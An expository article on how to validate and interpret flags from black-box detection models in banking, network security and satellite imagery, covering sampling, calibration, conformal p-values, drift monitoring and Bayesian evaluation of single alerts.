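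Security testers know which attacks they launched, but they can't be sure the rest of the traffic was harmless. Their records can also be wrong, as they were in the CICIDS2017 dataset. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists corrected versions of that dataset and its successor.

Sometimes nobody can establish whether the model was right. Investigators may never visit a suspected missile site in hostile territory, learn whether a flagged man belonged to an armed group, or discover that a customer with convincing invoices was laundering money. The validator can still measure how often the model agrees with experts, but should report the result as agreement, not accuracy.

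### Later dates and other places

With good labels, a validator can tell whether a model has learned anything useful. To detect a shortcut that works throughout the collected data, the validator also needs cases from a later date or another place.

*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) divided 9.5 million artificial transactions by date. The researchers trained the model on the earliest 6.65 million, set the threshold on the next 1.43 million and tested the model on the latest 1.43 million. They calculated each transaction's features only from earlier events, since a bank wouldn't have later information at the time. The Dutch Banking Association says that all of a customer's transactions should go on the same side of the split, or the model may do well just by recognising customers. With artificial data, though, using later transactions makes the test harder only if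 the simulated criminals or customers change over time.

A new type of attack can affect an intrusion detector's error rate more than a change in the data's date. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four detectors on a corrected version of CICIDS2017 and set each threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. He then removed one type of attack at a time from the training data and tested whether the detectors could find attacks of that type.

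| Detector | Attack types seen in training: detected | Attack types left out of training: detected |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 76% |
| XGBoost | 100% | 40% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 26% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 23% |

A buyer who looked only at the middle column would see no reason to prefer one detector to another. The results come from a single-author preprint and from attacks that one laboratory ran over five days, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. However, Zaro found a similar gap in the dataset's 2018 successor. When he split the data by date instead, three of the detectors still found 96% to 99.8% of known attacks, but their false positive rates rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. On a network with a million harmless events a day, that would add 4,000 to 6,000 false alarms a day.

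A detector that is accurate on one network can be much less accurate on another. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained random forests on two datasets. The models were 95% and 99.8% accurate on their own data, but accuracy dropped sharply when each model was tested on the other's dataset. In an earlier study by Cantone and colleagues (2024), near-perfect accuracy fell to the level of chance.

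Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, investigated why attack detectors for industrial equipment fail on new networks. Detectors can use port numbers, which direct traffic to particular programs, as a shortcut, so the researchers replaced the exact numbers with four broad categories. The detectors relied on the categories instead. The most influential category was 96 times as common in attacks on the training network as in attacks on one of the new networks, and 435 times as common as in attacks on the other.

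Hakim and colleagues also found that one of the two new networks seemed harder when they tested with equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, and the other seemed harder when they kept the natural proportions. A validator who wants to know how the model will perform in use should keep the natural proportions.

Results from satellite images are more mixed. The waste detector was 89% accurate in Greece, only about 4 percentage points lower than on its standard test. *Segment Anything for Satellite Imagery* (2025) mapped farm fields in images from early 2024 almost as well as in images from 2023, although it scored only about 17 out of 100 to begin with. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) compared a model on held-out images and on images from a real mission. On the mission images, the model was much worse at detecting clouds and slightly better at detecting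 floods. An agency therefore can't just subtract a fixed amount from a supplier's score, and has to test each task separately.

Testing in new places can also be stricter than necessary. *MethaneFuse* (2026), a detector of methane leaks, did worse in regions that its developers had left out of training. But their main test uses data from later dates, because leaks tend to recur at the same kinds of facility and the surroundings are real evidence of where to look. This reasoning applies to fixed sites such as gas plants, but not to mobile missile launchers.

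### A trial run without consequences

Next, the validator can let the model score live data for a few weeks without anyone acting on its flags. This shows how many alerts the model will produce. It also preserves evidence of whether a flag was right, which automatic blocking can destroy.

A trial run can reveal faults in the way an organisation installed a model. HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking regulator, describes a similar check on ordinary rules. The reviewers rebuilt banks' rules from their written specifications and compared the alerts with those from the live systems. Most rules worked as intended, but such comparisons can expose a wrong transaction code or a mistyped threshold. A bank can run the same transactions through the supplier's copy of a black-box model and its own, and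 check that the scores match, since it can't rebuild the model from its specification.

If the old system keeps running during the trial, the validator can compare its results with the new model's. Suppose the old rules lead to 100 reports and the new model to 120, with 80 in common. The model has then found 40 cases that the rules missed, but lost 20 that the rules caught. The Dutch Banking Association considers it unrealistic to require a new model to catch everything the old one did, and asks for a net improvement instead. This is reasonable if the 20 lost cases involve a mix of schemes. If they all involve the same scheme, the bank has stopped detecting it, which is why the association also recommends checking each type of crime separately.

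A silent trial can't show how criminals will respond once flags have consequences. Investigators also check the alerts it produces but have no reason to look at anything else, so the trial measures precision but not recall.

### Sampling below the threshold

To estimate how much the model misses, investigators have to examine cases it didn't flag. Suppose the bank with 10 million transactions picks 300 of its 9.9 million unflagged ones at random, and finds nothing illicit. If a share p of the unflagged transactions were illicit, the probability of drawing 300 innocent ones would be:

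(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the bank can be 95% confident that the share is no higher than about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a shortcut called the rule of three to surgeons who had seen no complications. For samples larger than 30, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

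A limit of 1% allows for about 99,000 missed cases among 9.9 million, when the actual number is 100. The model caught 900 illicit transactions, so its true recall is 90%, but the sample can't rule out a recall below 1%.

A much larger sample is of limited help. The bank would need to review about 29,700 transactions and find nothing illicit to show that it missed no more than 1,000, and even then recall could be as low as 47%. To lower that limit to 100, it would need to review about 297,000 and again find nothing illicit. A random sample of that size would contain three illicit transactions on average, so it would very rarely contain none.

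*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against treating such a limit as an estimate, because excessive caution can backfire when people use the figure to make decisions. It recommends combining the sample with everything else that is known. A bank manager could reasonably call 99,000 absurd if only about 1 in 10,000 transactions is illicit. But that base rate comes largely from detected crimes, so it can't show how many went undetected.

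The bank can learn more from the same number of reviews by concentrating on scores just below the threshold of 0.8. Suppose 70 of the 100 missed cases scored between 0.6 and 0.8, and the bank can afford 3,000 reviews:

| Where the bank samples | Unflagged transactions | Missed cases among them | Cases it would find on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, at random | 9,899,110 | 100 | 0.03 |
| Scores from 0.6 to 0.8 | 99,110 | 70 | 2.1 |
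| Scores below 0.6 | 9,800,000 | 30 | 0.01 |

Sampling near the threshold turns up about 70 times as many missed cases as sampling at random. If investigators found two this way, the bank could estimate that the model missed about 66 cases near the threshold, though the true number might be anywhere from about 8 to 240.

The bank still knows almost nothing about transactions that score below 0.6. The Dutch Banking Association suggests extrapolating from the sampled cases to lower scores, but accepts that the method needs more work. The method assumes that illicit transactions become steadily rarer as the score falls, which might not hold for the false invoices in the earlier example.

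The association also points out that investigators often review sampled cases more quickly than ordinary alerts, for instance without contacting the customer, so a case they mark as innocent may have received less scrutiny.

Sampling works better where illicit cases are less rare. One bank in the HKMA's review used a model to close low-risk alerts automatically and had staff check a sample. If a model closes 10,000 alerts and staff find no mistakes in a random sample of 300, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 100 wrongly closed alerts.

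### Planted cases

The validator can measure recall more directly by planting cases she knows are positive. She might add 200 invented laundering schemes to a copy of the bank's data and count how many the model flags. If it flags 180, its recall on schemes like these is probably between 85% and 93%, a far more precise estimate than the bank could get by checking 300 unflagged transactions. If nobody tells the investigators which cases are planted, she can also count how many correct flags they dismiss.

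The result applies only to the schemes someone thought to plant, and planted cases may be unrealistically easy to find. *KONTOGRAPH* describes a simulator and a detector written by the same developers, and it acknowledges that their invented schemes may stand out more than real ones.

Detectors can instead be tested on real attacks recorded on other networks. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti, in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), mixed such attacks with a network's own harmless traffic, and the detectors missed most of them. One detector scored 82% on botnets, on a combined measure of precision and recall, although its training data had contained no botnets. It may have learned something general about attacks, or it may have picked up harmless differences between the networks' traffic.

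To test a detector on satellite images, an army can park its own vehicles in different places and photograph them. Generating artificial images is cheaper. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) uses them to study how individual factors affect a detector. According to the paper, the images in existing test collections come from a narrow range of places and times, which makes it hard to tell which factor caused a failure. Generated images can separate the factors, but a detector may react to oddities in them that real images don't have.

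### Changes that should make no difference

Some tests don't require knowing the right answer. If the validator changes something irrelevant, such as a payment's internal reference number or the ground beneath a vehicle, the model's output should stay the same. If the output changes, she has found a fault, even if she doesn't know whether the original flag was correct.

She has to be sure the change is irrelevant. *Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?* (2025) tested models on images at a half, a quarter and an eighth of their original resolution. The labels came from the sharp originals, so the researchers still knew the answers. A launcher measuring 40 by 10 pixels would shrink to 20 by 5 at half resolution, and an analyst might reasonably expect a detector to find it. At an eighth, it would be 5 pixels long and about 1 wide, and a person might not recognise it either.

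A useless model that never flags anything can pass these tests, because its answer stays the same whatever the validator changes. Passing is also weak evidence that a model will catch new kinds of case. Zaro originally planned to use slightly altered versions of known attacks in place of new ones. His detectors found at least 91% of the altered attacks, but only 23% to 76% of the attack types left out of training. Hakim and colleagues also found no relationship between how well their detectors handled altered inputs and how well they worked on other networks.

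### Stated confidence and observed accuracy

If a model gives a confidence with each flag, the validator can check its calibration by grouping past flags by confidence and counting how many in each group were right. Suppose she does this for 600 objects that a detector labelled as missile launchers:

| Stated confidence | Objects | Really launchers | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 55% | 200 | 108 | 54% |
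| About 75% | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| About 95% | 200 | 142 | 71% |

This detector is overconfident, especially when its confidence is highest. Its scores are still useful because objects with higher scores are more often launchers, and analysts can read a score of 95% as roughly a 71% chance. With 200 objects in each group, the observed figures are accurate to within about 7 percentage points.

The correction may not work in another region. Suppose half the objects in the test were launchers, and a different detector was right 90% of the time when it stated 90% confidence. That score multiplied the odds that an object was a launcher by 9, from 1:1 to 9:1. In a region where only 1 object in 100 is a launcher, the same score raises the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of about 8%.

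Calibration can also hide differences between groups. If 80% of domestic payments scored 0.7 are illicit but only 60% of foreign ones are, the score may look well calibrated overall but be wrong for both groups. The Dutch Banking Association recommends checking that a score of 0.7 means the same risk in every group.

A well-calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. In the running example, a model that gave every transaction a 0.01% chance of being illicit would be perfectly calibrated, but investigators couldn't use it to decide which transactions to examine.

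### P-values for anomalies

The score from an anomaly detector usually has no such meaning, but a validator can convert it into one that does. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare each new case with a reference set of ordinary cases that the detector didn't train on. If higher scores are stranger and the reference set has n cases, the conformal p-value is:

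p = (1 + the number of reference scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

Suppose the manufacturer has 999 ordinary transfers to compare against. If four of them scored at least as high as tonight's transfer, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If none did, the p-value is 0.001, the smallest possible with 999 cases.

If a transfer is ordinary, the probability that it gets a p-value of 0.001 or less is at most 0.1%. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that this guarantee is largely independent of the scoring model, so it works for a black box. But a low p-value doesn't mean that a transfer is probably an attack, because a network with a million ordinary events a day would still produce about 1,000 false flags at that level.

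The figure of 1,000 false flags a day is an average over all the reference sets the company might have collected. Bates and colleagues warn that a user with an "unlucky" set may get too many false flags every day. The company flags anything stranger than all 999 reference cases, and by the rule of three there is a 5% chance that more than 0.3% of ordinary events are stranger than that. About one company in 20 would therefore get more than 3,000 false flags a day. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter version of the p-value that protects a chosen share of users, such as 95%, from this bad luck, but it can make real anomalies harder to detect.

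A company with a million events a day may prefer to limit the false discovery rate. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define it as the expected proportion of flags that are false. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts all m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position k where:

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k × q / m

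Here q is the proportion of false flags that the company will tolerate. The procedure flags the k events with the smallest p-values.

With a million events and a q of 10%, a p-value of 0.001 is small enough to flag an event only if at least 10,000 events have it. About 1,000 ordinary events will, so the procedure flags nothing unless about 9,000 others do too. With 99,999 reference cases, the smallest p-value is 0.00001, and only 100 events need to have it. On a typical day, about ten ordinary events would. If 100 attack events also did, the procedure would flag all 110, and about 9% of the flags would be false.

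All the p-values depend on the same reference set, so they aren't independent. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still works on average. But *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that the proportion of false flags in a particular batch can differ from the average. A company with a false discovery rate of 10% may therefore have days when far more than 10% of its flags are wrong.

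A flag counts as "false" here only if the event came from the same distribution as the reference set. The manufacturer's first backup to a new supplier would count as a true discovery, even though it isn't an attack. So a guarantee that, on average, 90% of flags are true discoveries doesn't mean that 90% are attacks.

The guarantee also assumes that ordinary events today resemble those in the reference set. If employees start using a new program that sends data at night, harmless transfers will get small p-values and false flags will increase. An intruder who was already active when the company collected its reference cases may have made hostile behaviour look ordinary. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (2025) found in simulations that an opponent who can alter a limited number of cases can disrupt the procedure's control of false discoveries. The guarantee does not cover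 recall, so it can hold even when an intruder whose traffic looks ordinary goes undetected.

### Monitoring for drift

Because conditions change, the validator has to keep testing the model after it goes into use. Banks can track precision fairly easily, since investigators review the alerts anyway. Most banks in the HKMA's review re-examined their systems every 12 to 24 months, and some also did so after events such as a surge in alerts or a new product launch.

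Investigators may take months to reach a conclusion, so banks also watch the model's inputs for early signs of change. One common measure is the Population Stability Index. It divides a feature's values into groups and compares each group's share of cases now (a) with its share at the time of testing (b):

PSI = sum of (a − b) × ln(a / b) over all groups

If the share of payments that leave an account within an hour rises from 10% to 20% after instant transfers are introduced, the index is 0.1 × ln(2) + (−0.1) × ln(0.8 / 0.9), or about 0.08. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is stable, so the bank might do nothing, even though this kind of change doubled its false flags in the earlier example. The index can also rise when nothing is wrong, for example when people spend more before a holiday. The Dutch Banking Association therefore treats a high value as a reason to investigate,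 not as proof of a problem.

The index barely responds to changes in criminal behaviour. If all 1,000 illicit transactions in the running example stopped leaving within an hour, the share of fast payments would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points, and the index would be about 0.0000001. Precision might fall as the model caught fewer criminals, but it is already only 0.9%, so investigators could mistake the small drop for an ordinary bad month. The bank is more likely to notice the change if it regularly runs planted cases through the model and keeps adding cases based on newly discovered schemes.

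## How can an analyst check a single flag that comes with no reason?

Tests on thousands of cases measure how often a model is right, but an analyst usually has to decide about one flag. She can treat it as a tip from an informant who won't explain himself but whose past accuracy is known. In the running example, the bank's model is right about once in 112 flags, so she can start with a probability of about 1 in 112 that this flag is right. To learn more, she has to investigate the payment.

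### Where the flag came from

The analyst first asks what data the model used, who labelled its training cases, and how old both are. Intelligence agencies ask similar questions about their other sources. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, tells analysts to describe what affects a source's quality, such as its age, its completeness and possible deception by an opponent.

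Sometimes this ends the check. If the importer's account looks six weeks old only because that is when the bank moved it to a new computer system, the model scored a false record. A wrong label can also survive for years if nobody checks its age, as happened at Minab. And if "suspicious" in the training data meant only that an investigator had once filed a report, the flag means this payment resembles ones investigators have reported.

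She should also ask whether the model's overall precision of 0.9% applies to this case. That figure is an average over all the bank's flags, and the precision for small importers might be higher or lower.

### An observation that would differ

Next, she lists rival explanations. The importer may be laundering money, paying a new supplier or moving the proceeds of a warehouse sale, or a thief may have taken over its account. Any of the four could explain why $40,000 left within an hour, so studying the speed of the payment won't tell her which is right. She needs evidence that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under another, such as a land registry entry showing that the warehouse was sold.

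It helps to write down beforehand what would count against the flag, because an investigator who just looks for something odd will usually find it. The British government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA, 2025) likewise expects analysts, in its standards, to be able to think of information that would contradict their hypothesis.

The analyst should check the flag against evidence the model didn't use. Suppliers can often list a model's inputs even if nobody can trace how it combines them. If the supplier won't list them, the analyst should assume that the model may have used anything in the bank's transaction database, and look for evidence outside it.

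### What a second test adds

Suppose the bank has a second test that also catches 90% of illicit payments and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. The two tests are independent if, among illicit payments and separately among innocent ones, the result of one doesn't change the probability that the other flags a payment. After the first flag, the odds that the payment is illicit are about 0.009 to 1. If the tests are independent, a second flag multiplies those odds by 90, to about 0.81 to 1, which is a probability of about 45%.

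If the second test draws on the same data, the ratio of 90 no longer applies. The analyst needs the ratio among payments that the first model has already flagged:

odds after both = odds after the first × P(second flag | illicit, first flag) / P(second flag | innocent, first flag)

Suppose a second model, trained on the same records, flags 95% of the illicit payments that the first one flagged. It also flags 60% of the innocent payments that the first one flagged, because the same harmless habits trigger flags from both models. The second flag then raises the odds that a payment is illicit by a factor of only about 1.6.

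| | Illicit payments left | Innocent payments left | Share illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first flag | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| After a second flag from a model using the same data | 855 | 59,994 | 1.4% |
| After a second flag from an independent test | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |

The bank can measure how much the two models' false alarms overlap without looking inside either model. It runs both on a million payments that it knows to be innocent. If each flags 1% of them and their mistakes are independent, they will have about 100 flagged payments in common. If they have 6,000 in common, they share most of their mistakes.

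The independent test would clear 99% of innocent payments but only 10% of illicit ones, so a clean result divides the odds that the flagged payment is illicit by about ten, leaving a probability of about 0.09%.

### A payment

Most evidence is weaker than a test with a likelihood ratio of 90. Suppose the investigator asks the importer for an invoice. Honest firms can produce one for 95% of such payments, and launderers, who can easily forge one, for 60%. A missing invoice then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.05 = 8 in favour of laundering. A plausible invoice has a ratio of 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.6, which is only weak evidence that the importer is honest.

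She then looks up the foreign recipient in a company register, which the model didn't use, and finds that one person controls both firms. If such shared control is present in 30% of laundering payments and 1% of innocent ones, the ratio is 30, and the probability of laundering rises from 0.9% to 21%.

If the invoice is also missing, that is weaker evidence here than usual, because people who own two firms often move money between them without one, whether or not they are criminals. If a quarter of innocent payments between related firms lack an invoice, the ratio for the missing invoice drops from 8 to 1.6, and the probability is 30% instead of 68%. Checking the land registry would be a better next step, because the importer can't easily forge an entry there.

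### An object in an image

Suppose a detector flags an object as a missile launcher, but the probability that it is one is only 8%, and the analyst thinks it may be a fuel truck. She could run the detector on another photograph that the same satellite took a minute later, but it will probably repeat any mistake. If it again flags 98% of the launchers it flagged the first time and 90% of the fuel trucks it mistook for launchers, a second flag raises the probability only to 9%.

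An image from a different sensor helps more, because whatever misled the camera may not affect it. Radar, for example, doesn't depend on light or paint. If 80% of launchers but only 10% of fuel trucks produce the radar pattern of a launcher, a match raises the probability that the object is a launcher from 8% to 41%. The analyst has to make sure that both images show the same object, since one vehicle may have replaced another between them.

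A radar match may not rule out a wreck, or a decoy with metal reflectors. Images from other dates can help with both, because an object that hasn't moved for three months and has no tyre tracks around it is more likely to be a wreck or a decoy than one that comes and goes. Public sources, such as business listings and local news, are more useful for learning how people use the buildings nearby.

### A network alert

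The flag on the 200 gigabytes that left the manufacturer's file server means there is about a 5% chance of theft. The detector used only network traffic, so the analyst checks the server's logs, which record the program and account that started the transfer. She finds a backup program running a job that an administrator scheduled last week. If 90% of innocent transfers but only 10% of thefts look like this in the logs, the odds of theft fall from 1:20 to 1:180, a probability of about 0.6%.

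An intruder with the administrator's password could have scheduled the same job or changed the logs. If the server immediately copies each log entry to another machine, the intruder will find that copy harder to change.

The analyst should also ask the server's owner, the person responsible for it, whether the transfer was planned. She should phone the owner on a number from the staff directory, because an intruder who controls the owner's email could reply that everything is fine. If she suspects the owner, she can ask the purchasing department whether the company has a contract with a new backup supplier.

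### Comparing explanations in a grid

Intelligence analysts have a formal method called analysis of competing hypotheses for comparing rival explanations. They write the hypotheses along the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. They favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes.

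Experiments give little reason to think that the method improves judgement. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who had just learned the method with untrained colleagues from the same cohort. The analysts who used it were marginally less accurate, and their probabilities more often broke basic rules, such as the rule that they must add up to 100%. Whitesmith (2019) found that the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people see the evidence.

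The method is weaker when the thing sought is rare. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, a study of how analysts apply the method, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out that its results depart from Bayes' rule when the hypotheses start with very unequal probabilities. Suppose the only evidence about the importer is the flag and a missing invoice. Both are consistent with laundering, and both count somewhat against an honest payment, so the grid favours laundering. Bayes' rule puts the probability of laundering at about 7%, because so few payments are illicit.

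These experiments tested one procedure, so they don't show that listing rival explanations is useless. The American and British standards both call for analysts to consider alternative explanations. An analyst can use a list of these explanations to choose her next test, and Bayes' rule to combine the results.

The analyst will have to guess many of the likelihood ratios, so she should try a range of values for each. If the ratio for shared ownership could be anywhere from 10 to 50, the probability that the importer is laundering money is between 8% and 31% before she considers the invoice. If she would do the same thing at 8% as at 31%, she doesn't need a better estimate.

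### Petrov's five missiles

In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, had minutes to judge a warning that American missiles were on their way. He later told TIME that the satellites had reported this "with the highest degree of certainty". He had no time to find out how the system had produced the warning, but he had other reasons to doubt it. According to the website Russia Matters, he had heard many times in briefings that an American attack would be massive, and his monitors showed only five missiles. Soviet ground radar also showed no sign of an attack.

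Petrov reported a false alarm. A six-month investigation found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

The radar was a separate sensor, so sunlight on clouds wouldn't have caused the same error. But it looked for missiles rising above the horizon, so the lack of a detection meant little until they should have been visible. Petrov could use the number of missiles immediately, though it would have misled him if the briefings were wrong about American plans. According to an account in the National Security Archive, he could relax only about 23 minutes later, after the missiles should have hit.

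He wasn't sure the warning was false. He told TIME that he had put the chances at 50-50 and didn't want to be responsible for starting a third world war. His decision therefore depended on the consequences of a mistake as well as on the evidence.

### How much evidence each action needs

The rule for blocking a network transfer, with its threshold of C / (C + L), also works for milder and harsher actions. A bank might estimate these amounts for the importer:

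| Action | Cost if innocent (C) | Loss prevented if illicit (L) | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the account | $5 | $2,000 | 0.25% |
| Ask for documents | $50 | $8,000 | 0.6% |
| Hold payments for a day | $500 | $10,000 | 4.8% |
| Freeze the account | $20,000 | $40,000 | 33% |

The first flag puts the probability of illicit activity at 0.9%, which is enough to justify watching the account and asking for documents. A second flag from a model that uses the same data raises the probability to 1.4%, which doesn't justify any further action. Shared ownership would raise it to 21%, enough to justify a hold, and a flag from an independent test would raise it to 45%, enough to justify a freeze.

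The table compares each action with doing nothing. If several actions pass, the bank should choose the one with the largest expected benefit. It should count the importer's losses as well as its own, or it will freeze accounts too readily.

Such a calculation can't settle whether to launch a strike, because a mistake may kill people, nobody can reverse it, and the law sets conditions that a large expected benefit doesn't override. Wayne McCool, a former senior US intelligence official, went further and argued that AI should have no part in targeting decisions, according to NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026), a conference report from a University of Virginia institute.

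*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise on election security in which 16 senior British officials worked with invented output from a classifier. They thought that AI output could usefully trigger an investigation but didn't justify high-stakes action on its own. They wanted corroboration from sources that people could interpret, and they had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than to determine their causes. The exercise showed what these officials were willing to accept, but it didn't test whether they would have made good decisions.

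### When there is no time to check

Hughes and colleagues warn that corroborating an AI's output by hand could use up the time it saved. Organisations that expect urgent flags can do some of the work beforehand. A bank can keep an up-to-date list of each customer's known suppliers, and a company can require staff to register large transfers in advance. Organisations can also agree on thresholds before a flag arrives, so that nobody has to estimate costs in a hurry.

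When an unexpected flag arrives, a reversible action can give the analyst time to check it. A bank can hold a payment for an hour. A security team can cut a file server's outside connections but leave it running, which stops any outbound transfer and preserves the server's memory for investigators.

The analyst may also want to check the deadline itself. A mobile launcher may leave within the hour, but a building will usually still be there tomorrow, although an attacker who waits may lose the advantage of surprise.

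Sometimes an analyst has no time to check a flag and no reversible action to take. The analyst can then judge the flag only by the model's record and the base rate. Urgency can increase the harm from waiting, but it doesn't make the flag more likely to be right. A commander who would not strike on an 8% chance given a day to decide has no better evidence when given only a minute. If the launcher is about to fire, moving people to shelter makes sense at a far lower probability than a strike does.

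### Reporting a flag to decision-makers

Intelligence agencies have begun to adapt their standards to AI. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) examines whether generative AI tools could meet two of the US standards. McMahon, a US government analyst on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, concluded that a tool would have to cite its original documents and separate facts from interpretation. For example, a summary of a surveillance report should mention that the driver ran red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street, not only that he drove "evasively".

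McMahon proposed a new rule requiring analysts who use generative AI to rely on independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He also recommended AI training for all intelligence staff and a permanent group to study how AI affects the standards. Finally, he proposed a "pre-mortem", in which one committee imagines how agencies will use an AI tool and another works out how this could contribute to an intelligence failure.

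An analyst could follow McMahon's rule when using a black box if she based her judgement on evidence she had checked herself. But the rule wouldn't cover most of the flags that banks, image analysts and security teams receive, because McMahon limited it to judgements made with generative AI and left out the large volume of data that other models process. Under the rule, an analyst could still treat the label "missile launcher" as a fact, although it is a model's interpretation of pixels.

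ODNI's directive *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defined AI broadly enough to include classifiers. It required that staff be able to challenge and reject a model's findings. Agencies also had to tell recipients of data when AI had produced or substantially influenced it, unless secrecy or operational needs prevented this. Such a notice can help an analyst judge whether two reports are independent. Without it, she may count one piece of evidence twice if both reports mention a launcher because of the same detector's flag.

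Decision-makers also need to know how uncertain the result is. Hughes and colleagues suggest that analysts reduce a model's technical measures to two, accuracy and past consistency, and combine these into one confidence rating. They also suggest putting further details in an annex and offering short expert briefings before high-stakes decisions. One official in their exercise knew so little about AI that they "didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

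A single rating is easy to read, but it can hide the base rate. For example, the bank's model is about 99% accurate, yet more than 99% of its flags are wrong, so decision-makers need the probability that this particular flag is right.

PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives standard terms for such probabilities. A probability of 0.9% is a "remote chance" and 45% is a "realistic possibility". In the American standards, 45% is on the border between "unlikely" and "roughly even chance", so allies may need the number as well as the term.

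Both countries' standards distinguish probability from analytical confidence, which is how sound the basis for a judgement is. The American directive forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence. A detector's "95% confidence" isn't a substitute for either, because it is only the model's own score.

These standards don't establish how much confidence a machine's finding deserves. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It* reported in 2026 that analysts were still experimenting with ways to validate and cite such findings. At the Virginia conference, Rebecca Hersman of the Centre for the Governance of AI warned that AI systems tend not to indicate when they lack an answer. An analyst can make up for this by saying when the evidence doesn't settle the question and naming the record that would.

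In British terms, the analyst would report the importer's 30% as "It is unlikely that this payment is laundering." The analyst might add in a second sentence that confidence is low, because they guessed several of the likelihood ratios and haven't yet searched the land registry. A manager who saw only the word "unlikely" might close the case, although by the bank's own estimates a 30% chance of laundering is more than enough to hold the payment for a day.

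## When is a good track record enough, and when is a reason required?

A bank that holds the importer's payment because of a 30% chance of laundering may have to defend that decision to its supervisor, the importer or a judge. It could offer the model's test results, the records its investigator found, or an explanation of which features raised the score. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether test results are enough. Existing rules also vary, depending on what the flag led to and who is asking for a justification.

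### The case for a track record

Doctors often rely on treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors had good evidence that both drugs helped.

A convincing reason can also be wrong, and trusting it over test results can harm people. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. Researchers stopped the trial early because these people developed cancer and died at higher rates than the control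 group.

Choosing a readable model over a more accurate black box means accepting more mistakes. Suppose the black box finds 95 out of 100 tumours and the readable model finds 90. A hospital that picks the readable model will miss five more tumours, and it should be able to say what patients gain in return. Doctors might make better decisions with a model they can follow, even if it is less accurate by itself, but the hospital would have to test this, because the fraud analysts who received explanations didn't make better decisions.

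Human experts can't always give their reasons either. Doctors adjust a treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses in ways they can't fully explain, and the security analysts who judged 83% of alarms correctly could rarely justify their answers.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a doctor can be justified in believing a medical algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, even if nobody can follow how it works. They call this view computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability can come from validation tests, checks that small changes don't upset the results, the past performance of similar algorithms, and expert knowledge.

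They also argue that explanations added afterwards don't solve the problem. A heat map is produced by a second algorithm, so a doctor needs a reason to believe that the map describes what the first algorithm did. She could ask for an explanation of the second algorithm, but then she would need a reason to trust that explanation too. If she tests the second algorithm, she has accepted that testing can justify trust, and she could have tested the first one. This is a good argument against relying on an untested heat map. It has less force against Rudin's readable models, which don't need a second algorithm to explain them.

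Durán and Jongsma consider justified belief necessary but "not sufficient" for a doctor to act on a reliable algorithm's recommendation, because she also has to consider matters such as her responsibility and the patient's wishes. Similarly, a bank investigator might justifiably believe there is a 45% chance that a payment is illicit, but this doesn't settle whether the bank may freeze the account without hearing from its owner.

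In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues found some of these arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear, the first being this gap between belief and action. Durán and Jongsma wrote in their *Response to our reviewers* that one of their critics' most prominent worries was about the merits of computational reliabilism.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

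A model's good record at catching launderers or intruders is weaker evidence that it will keep working than a good record at detecting tumours, because launderers and intruders change their methods when they learn what gets them caught. Tumours don't change their appearance to avoid a scanner. Some diseases do adapt, though. When bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, for example, doctors have to test their drugs again.

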